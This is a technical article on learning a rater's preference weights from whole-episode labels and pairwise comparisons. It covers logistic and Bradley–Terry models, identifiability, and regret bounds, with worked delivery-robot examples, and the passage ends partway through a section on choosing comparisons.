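# Learning human preferences over whole episodes from known features and unknown weights

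## Episodes, features and weights: the basic model

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their judgements. It suits tasks whose objective is hard to write down, such as how much room a robot should leave around pedestrians, or what makes one written answer better than another. In one widely used version, a designer decides in advance which properties of the behaviour to measure, and the learner, an algorithm, estimates how much the person cares about each property using only the person's verdicts on complete runs. This is a strong assumption, but it turns a vague question about somebody's values into the problem of estimating a list of numbers, and it lets theorists bound how much value an agent loses while it is still learning.

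An episode is one complete run of behaviour, such as a delivery, a drive or a whole answer to a question. Its trajectory is the record of its states and actions in order, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) for a run of H steps. The rater is the person whose judgements the learner is fitting. A feature map φ is a fixed function that turns a trajectory into a list of d numbers, the features. The learner is given φ but not the weights w, which are d numbers that measure how much the rater cares about each feature and whether the rater wants more or less of it. The episode's score, w·φ(τ), is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

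Suppose a delivery robot's runs are described by two features: the minutes a run takes and the number of times the robot passes close to a person. The rater's true weights are −0.2 per minute and −1 per close pass. Run A takes 5 minutes with 2 close passes, so it scores 5 × (−0.2) + 2 × (−1) = −3. Run B takes 8 minutes with no close passes and scores −1.6, so it is better by 1.4. The weights set an exchange rate, since this rater would accept five extra minutes to avoid one close pass. The model doesn't require the rater to have thought about it in those terms.

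*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) applies this model to a real system, a four-legged robot that shakes hands. The known features are the parameters of the handshake, and the software estimates each user's weights from the handshakes that the user picks.

### Why judge a whole run

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards that someone has to supply for every step. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. A person can easily look at the pile afterwards and see whether the robot did the job, but would find it hard to say what reward a particular arm movement deserves.

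Judging whole episodes also saves labour, because people don't have to label every state and action (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025). The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the saving as drastic.

There is also some evidence that moment-by-moment feedback is erratic. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected such feedback from 50 people on an agent in three games, and found that nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart had received very different values. This is a good reason to distrust moment-by-moment feedback, but it does not prove that people judge whole episodes more consistently.

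Another reason to compare whole episodes is that a short clip can end before the consequences of its actions appear. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it leaves out the crash, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Complete episodes avoid this problem, at least when actions have predictable results and both episodes start from the same state, because their totals include all the consequences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated raters compare full trajectories because total reward would be a dubious model of how people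 compare fragments.

However, a rating of a whole episode carries little information. If the rater dislikes a ten-minute delivery, the rating does not show which minute was responsible. Shorter clips would give finer detail but require interrupting the person more often, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance* treats the choice of length as an unsolved problem.

### Labels and comparisons

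The rater can answer in two forms. One is to watch a single episode and call it good or bad. Chatterji and colleagues assume a logistic model of this label:

P(good) = σ(w·φ(τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ maps any score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a 0.5 chance of "good", a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

The alternative is to watch two episodes and pick the better one. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, write the probability as

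P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(w·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))).

For the robot, B scores 1.4 higher than A, and σ(1.4) = 0.80, so the rater picks B four times out of five. Otherwise the rater picks A, through inattention or because the choice was fairly close.

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952, with each item's strength computed from its features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall (1973) with the idea of using features and Böckenholt (1988) with recasting the model as logistic regression.

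The two formulas have the same shape. If we write ψ for the difference φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), a comparison looks like a good-or-bad label on an imaginary episode with features ψ. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that ψ contains all the information a learner can get from the question, so the learner can discard the two trajectories once it has ψ.

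Unlike a comparison, a label needs a standard of goodness. The standard in the robot example is strange because both weights are negative. No run can score above zero, so even an instantaneous delivery with no close passes would be labeled "good" only half the time. Run A gets that label with probability 0.05 and run B with probability 0.17. Adding a third feature that equals 1 for every run fixes this. If its weight is 2, the probabilities rise to 0.27 for A and 0.60 for B, while the probability of preferring B to A stays at 0.80.

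Researchers don't entirely agree on what is easiest for the rater. Bıyık and colleagues hold that people cannot reliably assign a value to a single robot trajectory. In *APReL*, which describes a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) say that ratings burden the user more than comparisons do, but concede that a choice between two runs yields at most one bit of information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) largely agrees, and adds that a learner can easily credit the wrong cause when each answer carries so little information.

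*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) has a rater grade each episode from 0 to K−1, which conveys more than a yes or no. Each grade i has its own weight vector wᵢ, and its probability is proportional to exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)). With K = 2, this is the good-or-bad model with w = w₁ − w₀. Grades may well be a fair compromise, but a rater may use the scale differently from one day to the next, a problem that comparisons avoid.

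### Fitting the weights

The standard estimate is the w that makes the rater's actual answers most probable. For comparisons, let ψᵢ be the features of the preferred episode minus those of the other one in the i-th pair. The learner then minimises

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·ψᵢ)).

This is logistic regression with the differences ψᵢ as inputs and no intercept. For good-or-bad labels, the inputs are the features φ(τ) themselves. The deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes training reward models as logistic regression on reward differences. A reward model is the part of a language-model training pipeline that predicts which answers people prefer.

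L is convex. Its matrix of second derivatives is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ψᵢψᵢᵀ, with pᵢ = σ(w·ψᵢ), so L never curves downwards in any direction. It may have more than one minimum, but they all have the same loss. Chatterji and colleagues add a penalty ‖w‖²/2, which leaves exactly one minimum. Some such penalty is essential when there are few answers. If some w agrees with every answer so far, 2w fits them even better and 3w better still, so the unpenalised estimate grows without bound.

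Gradient descent shows what a single answer does. After each comparison the learner makes the update

w ← w + η(1 − σ(w·ψ))ψ,

where η is the step size and 1 − σ(w·ψ) is the probability that the current weights gave to the answer the rater did not choose. An answer that the weights already predicted moves them very little.

Suppose the robot starts from w = (0, 0) with η = 0.1. The rater prefers B to A, so ψ = (8 − 5, 0 − 2) = (3, −2). With zero weights, the model gives each run a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the update is 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, −2), which gives w = (0.15, −0.1). The weight on close passes has the right sign, but the weight on minutes is positive, as if the rater liked slower runs. This happens because the rater chose the slower run, and one comparison can't show that they chose it despite the extra minutes.

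Now the rater sees two runs with the same number of close passes, one lasting 5 minutes and the other 8, and prefers the faster. This time ψ = (−3, 0). The current weights gave that answer a probability of only σ(−0.45) = 0.39, so the update is 0.1 × 0.61 × (−3, 0), and w becomes about (−0.03, −0.1). Both weights now have the right sign, but their sizes are still poor. The estimated exchange rate is three minutes per close pass instead of the true five, and the predicted chance that B beats A is 0.53 when it should be 0.80.

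This result was partly luck, because under the true weights the rater prefers the 5-minute run to the 8-minute one only 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time, the rater would have given the opposite answer and pushed the weight on minutes further in the wrong direction. Over many answers, this randomness averages out. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

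A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over weights and updates it using p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) Πᵢ σ(w·ψᵢ). The spread of that distribution also helps the learner choose informative comparisons to ask about next.

### What the answers can reveal

Each comparison enters the likelihood only through w·ψ. If two sets of weights give the same w·ψ for every pair the rater judged, no statistical method can tell them apart. The rater's answers therefore give information about w only along the directions in which the compared episodes' features differ.

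A rater with weights (0.4, −0.1) enjoys a slow delivery and hardly minds close passes. For B against A, w·ψ = 0.4 × 3 + (−0.1) × (−2) = 1.4, the same as for the true rater. Both choose B 80% of the time, so repeating this question can't distinguish them. The question about 5 and 8 minutes can, because their choice probabilities differ on it.

| Weights (minutes, close passes) | Chance of preferring B to A | Chance of preferring 5 minutes to 8, equal passes |
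|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −1), the true rater | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| (0.4, −0.1), likes slowness | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| (−0.4, −2), true weights doubled | 0.94 | 0.77 |

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a bound on the error in the estimated weights w, measured along the comparisons in the data. The measure is the root mean square of the dot products between that error and each ψᵢ, the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. With n comparisons and d features, it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The theorem gives no guarantee along a direction that no comparison covers. In the paper's smallest example, two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them any number of times gives no information about the weight of the first feature, which has the same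 value in both.

Any feature with the same value in both runs cancels in this way. The extra feature that made the good-or-bad labels work therefore affects every label but cancels in comparisons. If the designer only shows the rater runs of equal length, minutes cancel too. Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all preferences between equal-length segments unchanged, yet can reverse the best behaviour when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In their grid-world example, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best plan would be to avoid the goal forever. Comparing whole runs of different lengths removes this ambiguity, because the number of steps no longer cancels.

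Some ambiguity remains even then, though it is mostly harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories reveal when the reward can be any function of single steps. With logistic noise, the comparisons don't determine the reward for steps the agent can never reach. They also can't detect reward being shifted between earlier and later steps, as long as every complete trajectory's total changes by the same constant. Neither ambiguity affects which behaviour is best in that environment.

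In the graded model of Elahi and colleagues, adding the same vector to all K weight vectors leaves every grade's probability unchanged. Their error bound assumes that a certain matrix of feature differences is invertible, but because of this invariance it never is unless one of the vectors is fixed, for example by setting w₀ = 0. The matrix is therefore never invertible in the model as they set it up, so the penalised fit they suggest for non-invertible cases always applies.

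Features that always move together are a more practical worry. Suppose that on the robot's usual route, avoiding a close pass always adds exactly a minute and a half of detour. Every pair of runs then differs by some multiple of (3, −2), so the learner gets evidence only about 3w₁ − 2w₂. Penalizing the size of w does not help, because it selects the shortest weights that fit. With plenty of data these are about (0.32, −0.22), which have the wrong sign on minutes however many pairs the rater judges. Predictions on the usual route are still correct, since they all depend on 3w₁ − 2w₂. But in an empty corridor, where going slowly gains nothing, the robot will still go slowly because the weights reward extra minutes.

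Doubling the weights to (−0.4, −2) changes the size of w but not its direction. Every ranking of runs stays the same, so a perfectly consistent rater would give identical answers under both sets of weights. Biyik and colleagues therefore restrict w to a length of at most 1. Under the logistic model, however, the size of w affects how consistent the answers are. With the doubled weights, the model predicts B over A 94% of the time instead of 80%. But this also depends on how much noise one assumes. If the formula includes a temperature T, σ(w·ψ/T), the doubled weights with T = 2 give 80% again. Setting T = 1 is a convention. Researchers studying human choice knew of this problem long before anyone trained robots this way. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, starts from the observation that choices give information only about differences in utility and that the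 scale cannot be determined.

A rater's inconsistency is useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic noise reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order. The order alone can be too little to determine the right choice. Knox and colleagues imagine a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is the right choice if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, yet in both cases the rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing.

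Without the noise model, we also learn little from the two answers in the robot example. If we treat them as infallible, they show only that the rater dislikes delay and considers a close pass worse than a minute and a half of delay. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) treat answers as noisy or infallible depending on their source. They fit the logistic model to some simulated answers, but when a language model supplies the answers, they search for any weights that satisfy all of them. Skalse and colleagues caution that the extra information from noise depends heavily on the noise having exactly the logistic form. The ratio between two weights is usually safer to interpret than the size of either.

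### Kinds of feature map

All of this takes φ as given, and in practice designers fill it in very different ways.

- An indicator for every combination of state, action and time step assumes almost nothing about the rater, but a robot with 100 locations, 4 moves and 50 steps would already need 20,000 weights.
- Additive physical quantities are measurements summed over the steps of a run, like the robot's minutes and close passes or, in the pandemic task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the share of the population in critical condition.
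- Statistics of the whole episode need not be sums at all, as with the maximum altitude of the ball in the simulated tossing task of *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).
- Learned embeddings are numbers from inside a neural network, which *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) obtains by training the network first, freezing it, and then fitting linear weights to the output of its second-to-last layer.

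Additive features make planning easier because the score splits into a reward for each step, which ordinary planning methods can maximise. But when the rater compares whole trajectories, fitting the weights doesn't require features to be sums over steps, as Bıyık and colleagues point out in describing their library. Non-additive features instead make planning harder. With a feature such as maximum altitude, the best next action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and Pacchiano and colleagues have to let their agent choose among policies that use the whole history.

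A short hand-made list of features needs few answers from the rater, and a person can interpret the resulting weights, such as five minutes per close pass. But the list can omit something the rater cares about, and then no weights will be right. Embeddings leave out less, but they can have thousands of features, and the individual weights mean nothing to a reader. The assumption that φ is fixed is also less realistic for embeddings. For language models, Zhu and colleagues take φ to be the network with its last layer removed and fit only the final weights. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as their example, φ can also change while the reward model trains.

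## One good-or-bad label per episode

Suppose the rater watches each run once, calls it good or bad, and gives no other feedback. The learner also doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions, so it has to learn this and the rater's preferences at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues prove that a learner with known features can still approach the best possible behaviour. Their analysis also makes the drawbacks of the assumption fairly easy to see.

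### The setting

The agent acts for N episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. After each episode it receives one label, which is "good" with probability σ(w·φ(τ)). It knows φ, and every φ(τ) has length at most 1. It doesn't know w, but it knows an upper bound B on the length of w, so every score w·φ(τ) lies between −B and B.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value here is the probability that an episode run under it is labeled "good". Regret is the total value lost over all episodes by not following the best policy. If the best policy would earn "good" 90% of the time and the agent earns it 60% of the time in each of its first 100 episodes, its regret is 30, meaning it has lost 30 "good" labels on average. An agent that never improves adds the same regret every episode, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, N. A guarantee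 that the agent learns therefore requires a proof that its regret grows more slowly than N.

### The algorithm

The agent acts as if everything it doesn't yet know will turn out well, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimism was justified, the agent earns good labels. If not, it has at least learned something about a policy it had overrated. Each episode goes like this:

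1. The agent fits the weights to all the labels so far, using logistic regression with the penalty ‖w‖²/2. Call the result ŵ.
2. It computes the design matrix M, which is κI plus the sum of φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ over all past episodes. M records which directions in feature space those episodes have covered. The number κ is the curvature constant, which gets its own explanation below.
3. For any trajectory it might produce, it computes an uncertainty u(τ) = √(φ(τ)ᵀM⁻¹φ(τ)). It then raises the predicted chance of "good" from σ(ŵ·φ(τ)) to σ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ·β·u(τ), with a cap at 1. The multiplier β is large enough that, with high probability, the true chance is never above this figure.
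4. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action in each state. Every step also earns a second bonus, which starts at 2 and eventually shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
5. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total of predicted chance and bonuses in the estimated environment, runs that policy for one episode, and adds the new trajectory and label to its data.

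For example, with two features and κ = 5, M has 100 and 5 on its diagonal if all 95 past episodes had features (1, 0). Another episode with features (1, 0) then has uncertainty √(1/100) = 0.1, while an episode with features (0, 1) has uncertainty √(1/5) ≈ 0.45. The unfamiliar episode therefore gets a bonus about 4.5 times as large.

The cap prevents this in the example. The formula for β gives about 117,000 for B = 1, N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, so even the familiar run gets a bonus of about 26,000. That bonus is added to a probability, which the cap limits to 1, so both runs get an estimate of 1. Anyone using the method would have to reduce β by hand and lose the guarantee.

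### What the regret bound contains

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is with high probability at most

[H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))]·√N + (H+S)HSA.

The important part is √N. It means that the average loss per episode falls like 1/√N, so four times as many episodes halve it.

The √N comes from optimism and from how M grows. The agent's estimate for its chosen policy is at least as high as the best policy's true value, so the regret in an episode is at most the amount by which the agent overestimated the policy it ran. The bonuses limit that amount. The bonuses for uncertain features can't stay large, because every episode adds to M in the direction of its own features. The squares u(τ)² over all N episodes sum to at most 2d·log(1 + N/(κd)), which grows only logarithmically with N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties u(τ) therefore sum to at most √N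 times the square root of that bound.

The term H√((H+S)SA) comes from learning the transitions. It contains SA because the agent has to try every action in every state. The factor √(H+S) appears because the label depends on the whole run, so the proof has to control the estimation error after every possible partial history at once. The H² term accounts for chance differences between the visit bonuses the agent expected and those on its actual runs. Learning the weights adds √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2)). The part without √N is a one-off contribution from state-action pairs that the agent has hardly visited.

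The transition term looks slightly too small. The proof counts N visits to state-action pairs in N episodes, but N episodes of H steps contain NH visits. Correcting this multiplies the term by √H but doesn't affect the √N rate. For comparison, the best achievable regret in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward at every step, is about √(HSAN).

### The curvature constant

The label is a coin flip whose bias depends on the score. Near a score of 0, a small change in the score changes the bias noticeably. At an extreme score the logistic curve is almost flat, and the labels look the same whether the score is 9 or 10. The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over all the scores the agent considers possible, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the curve. The flattest points are at −B and B, so in the worst case

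κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B).

| B | Chance of "good" at score B | κ | Labels needed to estimate that score with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

Chatterji and colleagues give e^B as the bound on κ, which is a little too low. When B = 0, every label is a fair coin flip and κ is 4, but e^B is 1. The error is harmless because κ never exceeds 4e^B, which is only four times the printed bound.

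B can be large even for an ordinary rater. Take the delivery robot with weights of −0.2 per minute, −1 per close pass and 2 for the constant feature, and suppose no run lasts more than 10 minutes or has more than 3 close passes. To keep the length of φ(τ) within 1, we can divide each feature by its maximum and then divide all three by √3. The weights must then grow to keep the scores the same, and their length becomes 7.1. That makes κ about 1,265, although this rater's actual scores only run from −3 to 2, where 1/σ′(z) is at most about 22. κ is so much larger because its definition covers every w of length up to B, including weights that point in the same direction as the feature vector of the most extreme run.

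With these numbers, the bound on regret from learning three weights is roughly 2,800·√N. Regret over N deliveries can't exceed N, so the bound is informative only beyond about 8 million deliveries. It also gets weaker as the rater becomes more consistent, because a more consistent rater has a longer weight vector.

### When the best action depends on the past

Even when the features are additive, so that the score is a sum over steps, the best action can depend on the past as well as on the current state and the time left. This is because the agent maximises σ of the score rather than the score itself.

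Suppose the last decision in an episode is between a sure +1 and a gamble with even chances of +3 and −1. Both options add 1 to the score on average.

| Score so far | Chance of "good" with the sure +1 | Chance of "good" with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | σ(−3) = 0.047 | (σ(−1) + σ(−5))/2 = 0.138 |
| 2 | σ(3) = 0.953 | (σ(5) + σ(1))/2 = 0.862 |

The logistic curve bends upwards below 0 and downwards above it, so an agent that is behind should gamble and an agent that is ahead should play safe. A Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state and the step number, can't choose between the two based on the running score. The best policy has to track at least that score.

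Whether this is desirable depends on what the label means. If the rater only cares about success or failure, taking risks late in a failing run is sensible. But a delivery robot that has already passed too close to several people would also start taking risks, because the run would probably be labelled bad anyway, and most raters would hate that. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by changing the objective. Its agent treats the labels as evidence about the score and maximises the expected score. The two options above then have equal expected scores whatever happened earlier, and a Markovian policy is enough.

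### A version that a computer could run

The last step of the algorithm searches over all policies that may use the full history. A 30-step episode with 4 actions has about 10¹⁸ action sequences, which is too many to try. Chatterji and colleagues therefore give a second version, for additive features, that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The agent can now plan using three running totals instead of the full history: the estimated score so far and the sums of the two kinds of bonus. It rounds these totals and plans backwards from the last step. This takes polynomial time but is still slow. For 30 steps and a planning error of 0.1, each total would need 108,000 rounding levels even if it never exceeded 1, giving more than 10¹⁵ combinations for each state.

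The uncertainty u(τ) of a whole run isn't a sum over steps, so it doesn't fit into this kind of planning. The second version replaces it with the sum of the uncertainties of the single steps. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than u(τ), so the agent remains optimistic, but it can be much larger if past episodes have covered some directions poorly. To prevent that, the agent first trains a set of exploratory policies. It repeatedly finds the direction in feature space that its data cover worst and trains a policy to move as far as possible in that direction. This stage needs no labels, since the agent can compute everything from φ. Later, in episode t, it follows one of these policies, chosen at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is one time in 10 at episode 1,000 and one in 100 at episode 1,000,000.

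That comes to about 15,000 exploratory episodes in the first million, and the regret bound now grows like N^(2/3) instead of √N. At a million episodes, N^(2/3) is 10,000 and √N is 1,000.

The proof also needs an explorability condition. The features of different steps must be orthogonal, and for every unit vector v, some policy must achieve an expected v·φ(τ) of at least ω, a fixed positive number that appears in the denominator of the bound.

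This condition is very restrictive. It excludes the two most obvious kinds of additive feature, hand-made totals and complete sets of indicators, so the efficient version's guarantee covers neither. Hand-made totals such as the robot's minutes violate orthogonality, because a minute spent at step 1 and a minute spent at step 2 count towards the same feature. A set of indicators for every combination of state, action and step satisfies orthogonality but violates the other requirement. Exactly one indicator equals 1 at each step of any run, so the sum of the step 1 indicators minus the sum of the step 2 indicators is always 0, and no policy can make progress in that direction. The condition does hold, for example, if the agent makes one yes-or-no choice per step and feature h is 1/√H or −1/√H depending on choice h.

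### The grid experiment and the price of an expressive map

Chatterji and colleagues report one experiment. In each episode, an agent moves around a 10 × 15 grid for 30 steps, with a random starting cell and a random goal. It gets a label of 1 if it spends the last three steps at the goal or next to it, and 0 otherwise. They average the results over 40 independent runs and conclude that the agent can learn a good policy from this feedback.

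The experiment does not test the theorem, though. The agent is a small neural network that sees its own position and the goal's. It learns by policy gradient, a method that makes the actions from successful runs more likely, using 30 sample runs per update. It has no feature map, fits no weights and uses no bonuses, and its labels follow a fixed rule rather than a logistic model. The result shows that one label per episode can be enough in an easy task, but it does not support the √N bound.

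With one indicator for each combination of cell, action and step, the analysed algorithm would need 150 × 4 × 30 = 18,000 features on this grid. This is enough only if the goal is fixed. If the goal moves between episodes, the state must also include the goal's location, which raises the count to 2.7 million.

The bound contains d^(3.5), so with 18,000 features it gives no useful guarantee until N passes 10³⁰. Much of that number probably comes from slack in the proof. But even if the term for learning the weights were only d·√N, the bound would give no useful guarantee for the first 324 million episodes.

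Having many features also increases B. If every indicator has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, no run can score above 3 or below −3. But the weight vector has 18,000 entries, and its length is 73 after φ is rescaled to length 1, so κ exceeds 10³¹.

At the other extreme, two features would be enough: a constant and c, the number of the last three steps that the agent spends near the goal. With a score of 10c − 25, the label is "good" 99.3% of the time when c = 3 and 0.7% of the time when c = 2. But to define c, the designer must already know that the rater looks only at the last three steps.

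### Sums and grades instead of labels

The logistic curve causes most of this trouble. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a setting without it. At the end of each episode, the agent sees the sum of the rewards for its steps, plus some noise. The features count the visits to each state-action pair, and the agent estimates each pair's reward by least squares.

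A sum is far more informative than a label. If the delivery robot's rater could report exact scores, three runs would be enough to find all three weights. Suppose a 5-minute run scores 1 and an 8-minute run scores 0.4, both without close passes. The weight on time is then −0.2 per minute, and the constant is 2. If a 5-minute run with 2 close passes scores −1, the weight on close passes is −1 per pass. A sum is also just as informative at a score of 10 as at 0, so the bounds contain no κ. But few people could report such numbers on a consistent scale.

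When the agent knows the transitions, the optimistic method of Efroni and colleagues has regret of order SAH√N, but before each episode it must solve a problem that is NP-hard in general. As an alternative, they use Thompson sampling, in which the agent adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with more noise where it has less data, and plans as if the noisy rewards were true. Each noisy reward still belongs to a single state-action pair, so ordinary step-by-step planning works. The regret bound is larger by a factor of √(SA). When the transitions are unknown, they add a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs, and the bound is of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N.

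*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) improves on this. For unknown transitions, its bound is smaller than the one it lists for Efroni and colleagues by a factor of SA√H, which is about 3,300 for a grid with 150 cells, 4 actions and 30 steps. The new bound holds even if an adversary chooses the rewards.

Elahi and colleagues have raters grade each episode from 0 to K−1, which is feedback between a good-or-bad label and a sum of rewards. They also prove a √N bound, but only for an agent that already knows the transitions. Their bound grows much faster with B. It contains the factor e^(4B)/η, where η = e^(−4B)/2, so the factor equals 2e^(8B). For B = 1 this is about 6,000, while the corresponding factor for good-or-bad labels, √κ, is 2.3.

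The bound also divides by λ, the smallest eigenvalue the data matrix has at any point during learning. As explained in the previous section, λ is 0 unless one grade's weights are fixed. Fixing them isn't enough, because the minimum includes the first episode, and a single episode covers at most one direction in feature space. The bound would need a warm-up phase to be finite.

The size of their bonus depends on the data collected so far, but in any one episode it's the same for every trajectory the agent might produce. Apart from a cap at the highest grade, it therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer unfamiliar runs to familiar ones. In the experiments, Elahi and colleagues replace the theoretical width of this bonus with 10/√n, where n is the number of episodes. For K = 4, B = 1 and 95% confidence, the theoretical width would be at least 48,000 times larger even if λ were 1. They disclose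 the substitution, but it means that the experiments don't test the theorem.

The experiments show how well a short list of features can work when it includes everything the grades depend on. On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent has 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous cell. The feature map has seven features, compared with 12,800 for a full set of indicators: the final distances to the goal and to the danger, indicators for ending at either, and one indicator per coin. The agent learned a good policy within 6,000 episodes, and replacing some of the grades with random ones slowed its learning. However, the grades came from weights on these same seven features, so the feature map could not have left out anything that affected them.

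### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Newer work has mostly changed the question that Chatterji and colleagues asked, and doing so has settled part of it. Du and colleagues divide each episode into m equal segments and collect one label per segment, so m = 1 gives one label per episode. They assume that each step's reward is between −r_max and r_max, so a segment's score is at most x = H·r_max/m in absolute value. The constant in their analysis is e^x + 2 + e^(−x), which is the formula for κ with x in place of B. In the example of 18,000 small weights, this constant is 22 instead of 10³¹.

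They also prove a lower bound. If the aim is to maximise the expected score, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows almost like e^(x/2), which is roughly √κ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend this to known additive features with unknown weights. They show that for any algorithm there is an environment in which the regret is at least of order

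e^(H·r_max/(2m))·d·√(Nm).

So an exponential factor and a factor of d are both unavoidable in the worst case. The paper's algorithm nearly matches the exponential factor and plans efficiently because it uses Thompson sampling. However, the analysis assumes that the same features also determine the transition probabilities. This is a strong assumption for a short list of features, since minutes and close passes don't predict where a robot will be next.

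A few extra labels per episode help a lot. If H·r_max = 10, the factor e^(5/m)·√m, where m is the number of labels per episode, is 148 for one label, 17 for two and 6 for five. More labels then bring little improvement. The factor is 5.2 for ten labels and rises to 5.7 for twenty, because every label adds its own randomness however short the segment. With noisy sums in place of labels, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order d√(HN), and the number of segments hardly matters. Shorter segments give more sums, but each carries less information about the weights, and the two effects cancel.

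They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. Equal segments gave the best bound, so adapting the cuts to the trajectory seems to help little, though an upper bound can't rule out a larger benefit. Seeing the trajectory does matter. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuo and colleagues (2026) that an agent which sees only each episode's total reward, and not its trajectory, has worst-case regret exponential in H.

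None of these lower bounds applies to the original objective of earning as many "good" labels as possible. Raising a run's score from 9 to 10 is a large gain for an agent that maximises the score, but it increases the chance of "good" only from 0.99988 to 0.99995. Where good labels are nearly certain, they reveal little, but mistakes also lose few of them, so the √κ in Chatterji and colleagues' bound may be partly an artefact of the proof. This argument doesn't apply when nearly every run is bad, because the labels are just as uninformative but the agent may be missing a policy that would do far better.

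In the environment Liu and colleagues use in their proof, every step earns close to the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The rater therefore calls nearly every run good, and the labels can't separate the best policy from one that is slightly worse. A stricter rater, who in effect subtracts a constant from every score, would give more useful labels, because the subtraction would move these runs to the steep part of the curve without changing which is best. Asking the rater to compare two runs has the same effect, because whatever the runs have in common cancels.

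## Comparing two episodes

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee replace the single label with a comparison. In each of N rounds, the learner runs two policies, and the rater picks the better of the two resulting episodes. Here φ can be any known function of the whole episode. As before, φ(τ) has length at most 1 and w has length at most B.

The regret of a round is the best policy's expected score minus the average expected score of the two policies compared. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) calls this average regret and contrasts it with weak regret, which counts only the better of the two. Average regret suits a delivery robot, because both runs affect pedestrians. Weak regret makes more sense when a user reads two drafts and throws one away.

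### Maximising the score

Like Du and colleagues, we aim to maximize the expected score, not the chance of a "good" label. A policy without memory is therefore enough when the features are additive.

With other features it may not be. Suppose one feature is the robot's smallest distance from any person during the run. If the robot has already passed someone at 30 cm, passing the next person at 40 cm doesn't change the feature, so it may as well take the shortcut. Otherwise it should go around. Adding the smallest distance so far to the state would solve the problem in this example, but not every feature has such a compact summary.

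### Choosing an informative pair

The learner fits the weights ŵ by penalised logistic regression on the feature differences ψ between compared episodes. It then draws a confidence set around ŵ. This set is an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. It is narrow in directions where the compared episodes differed a lot and wide elsewhere.

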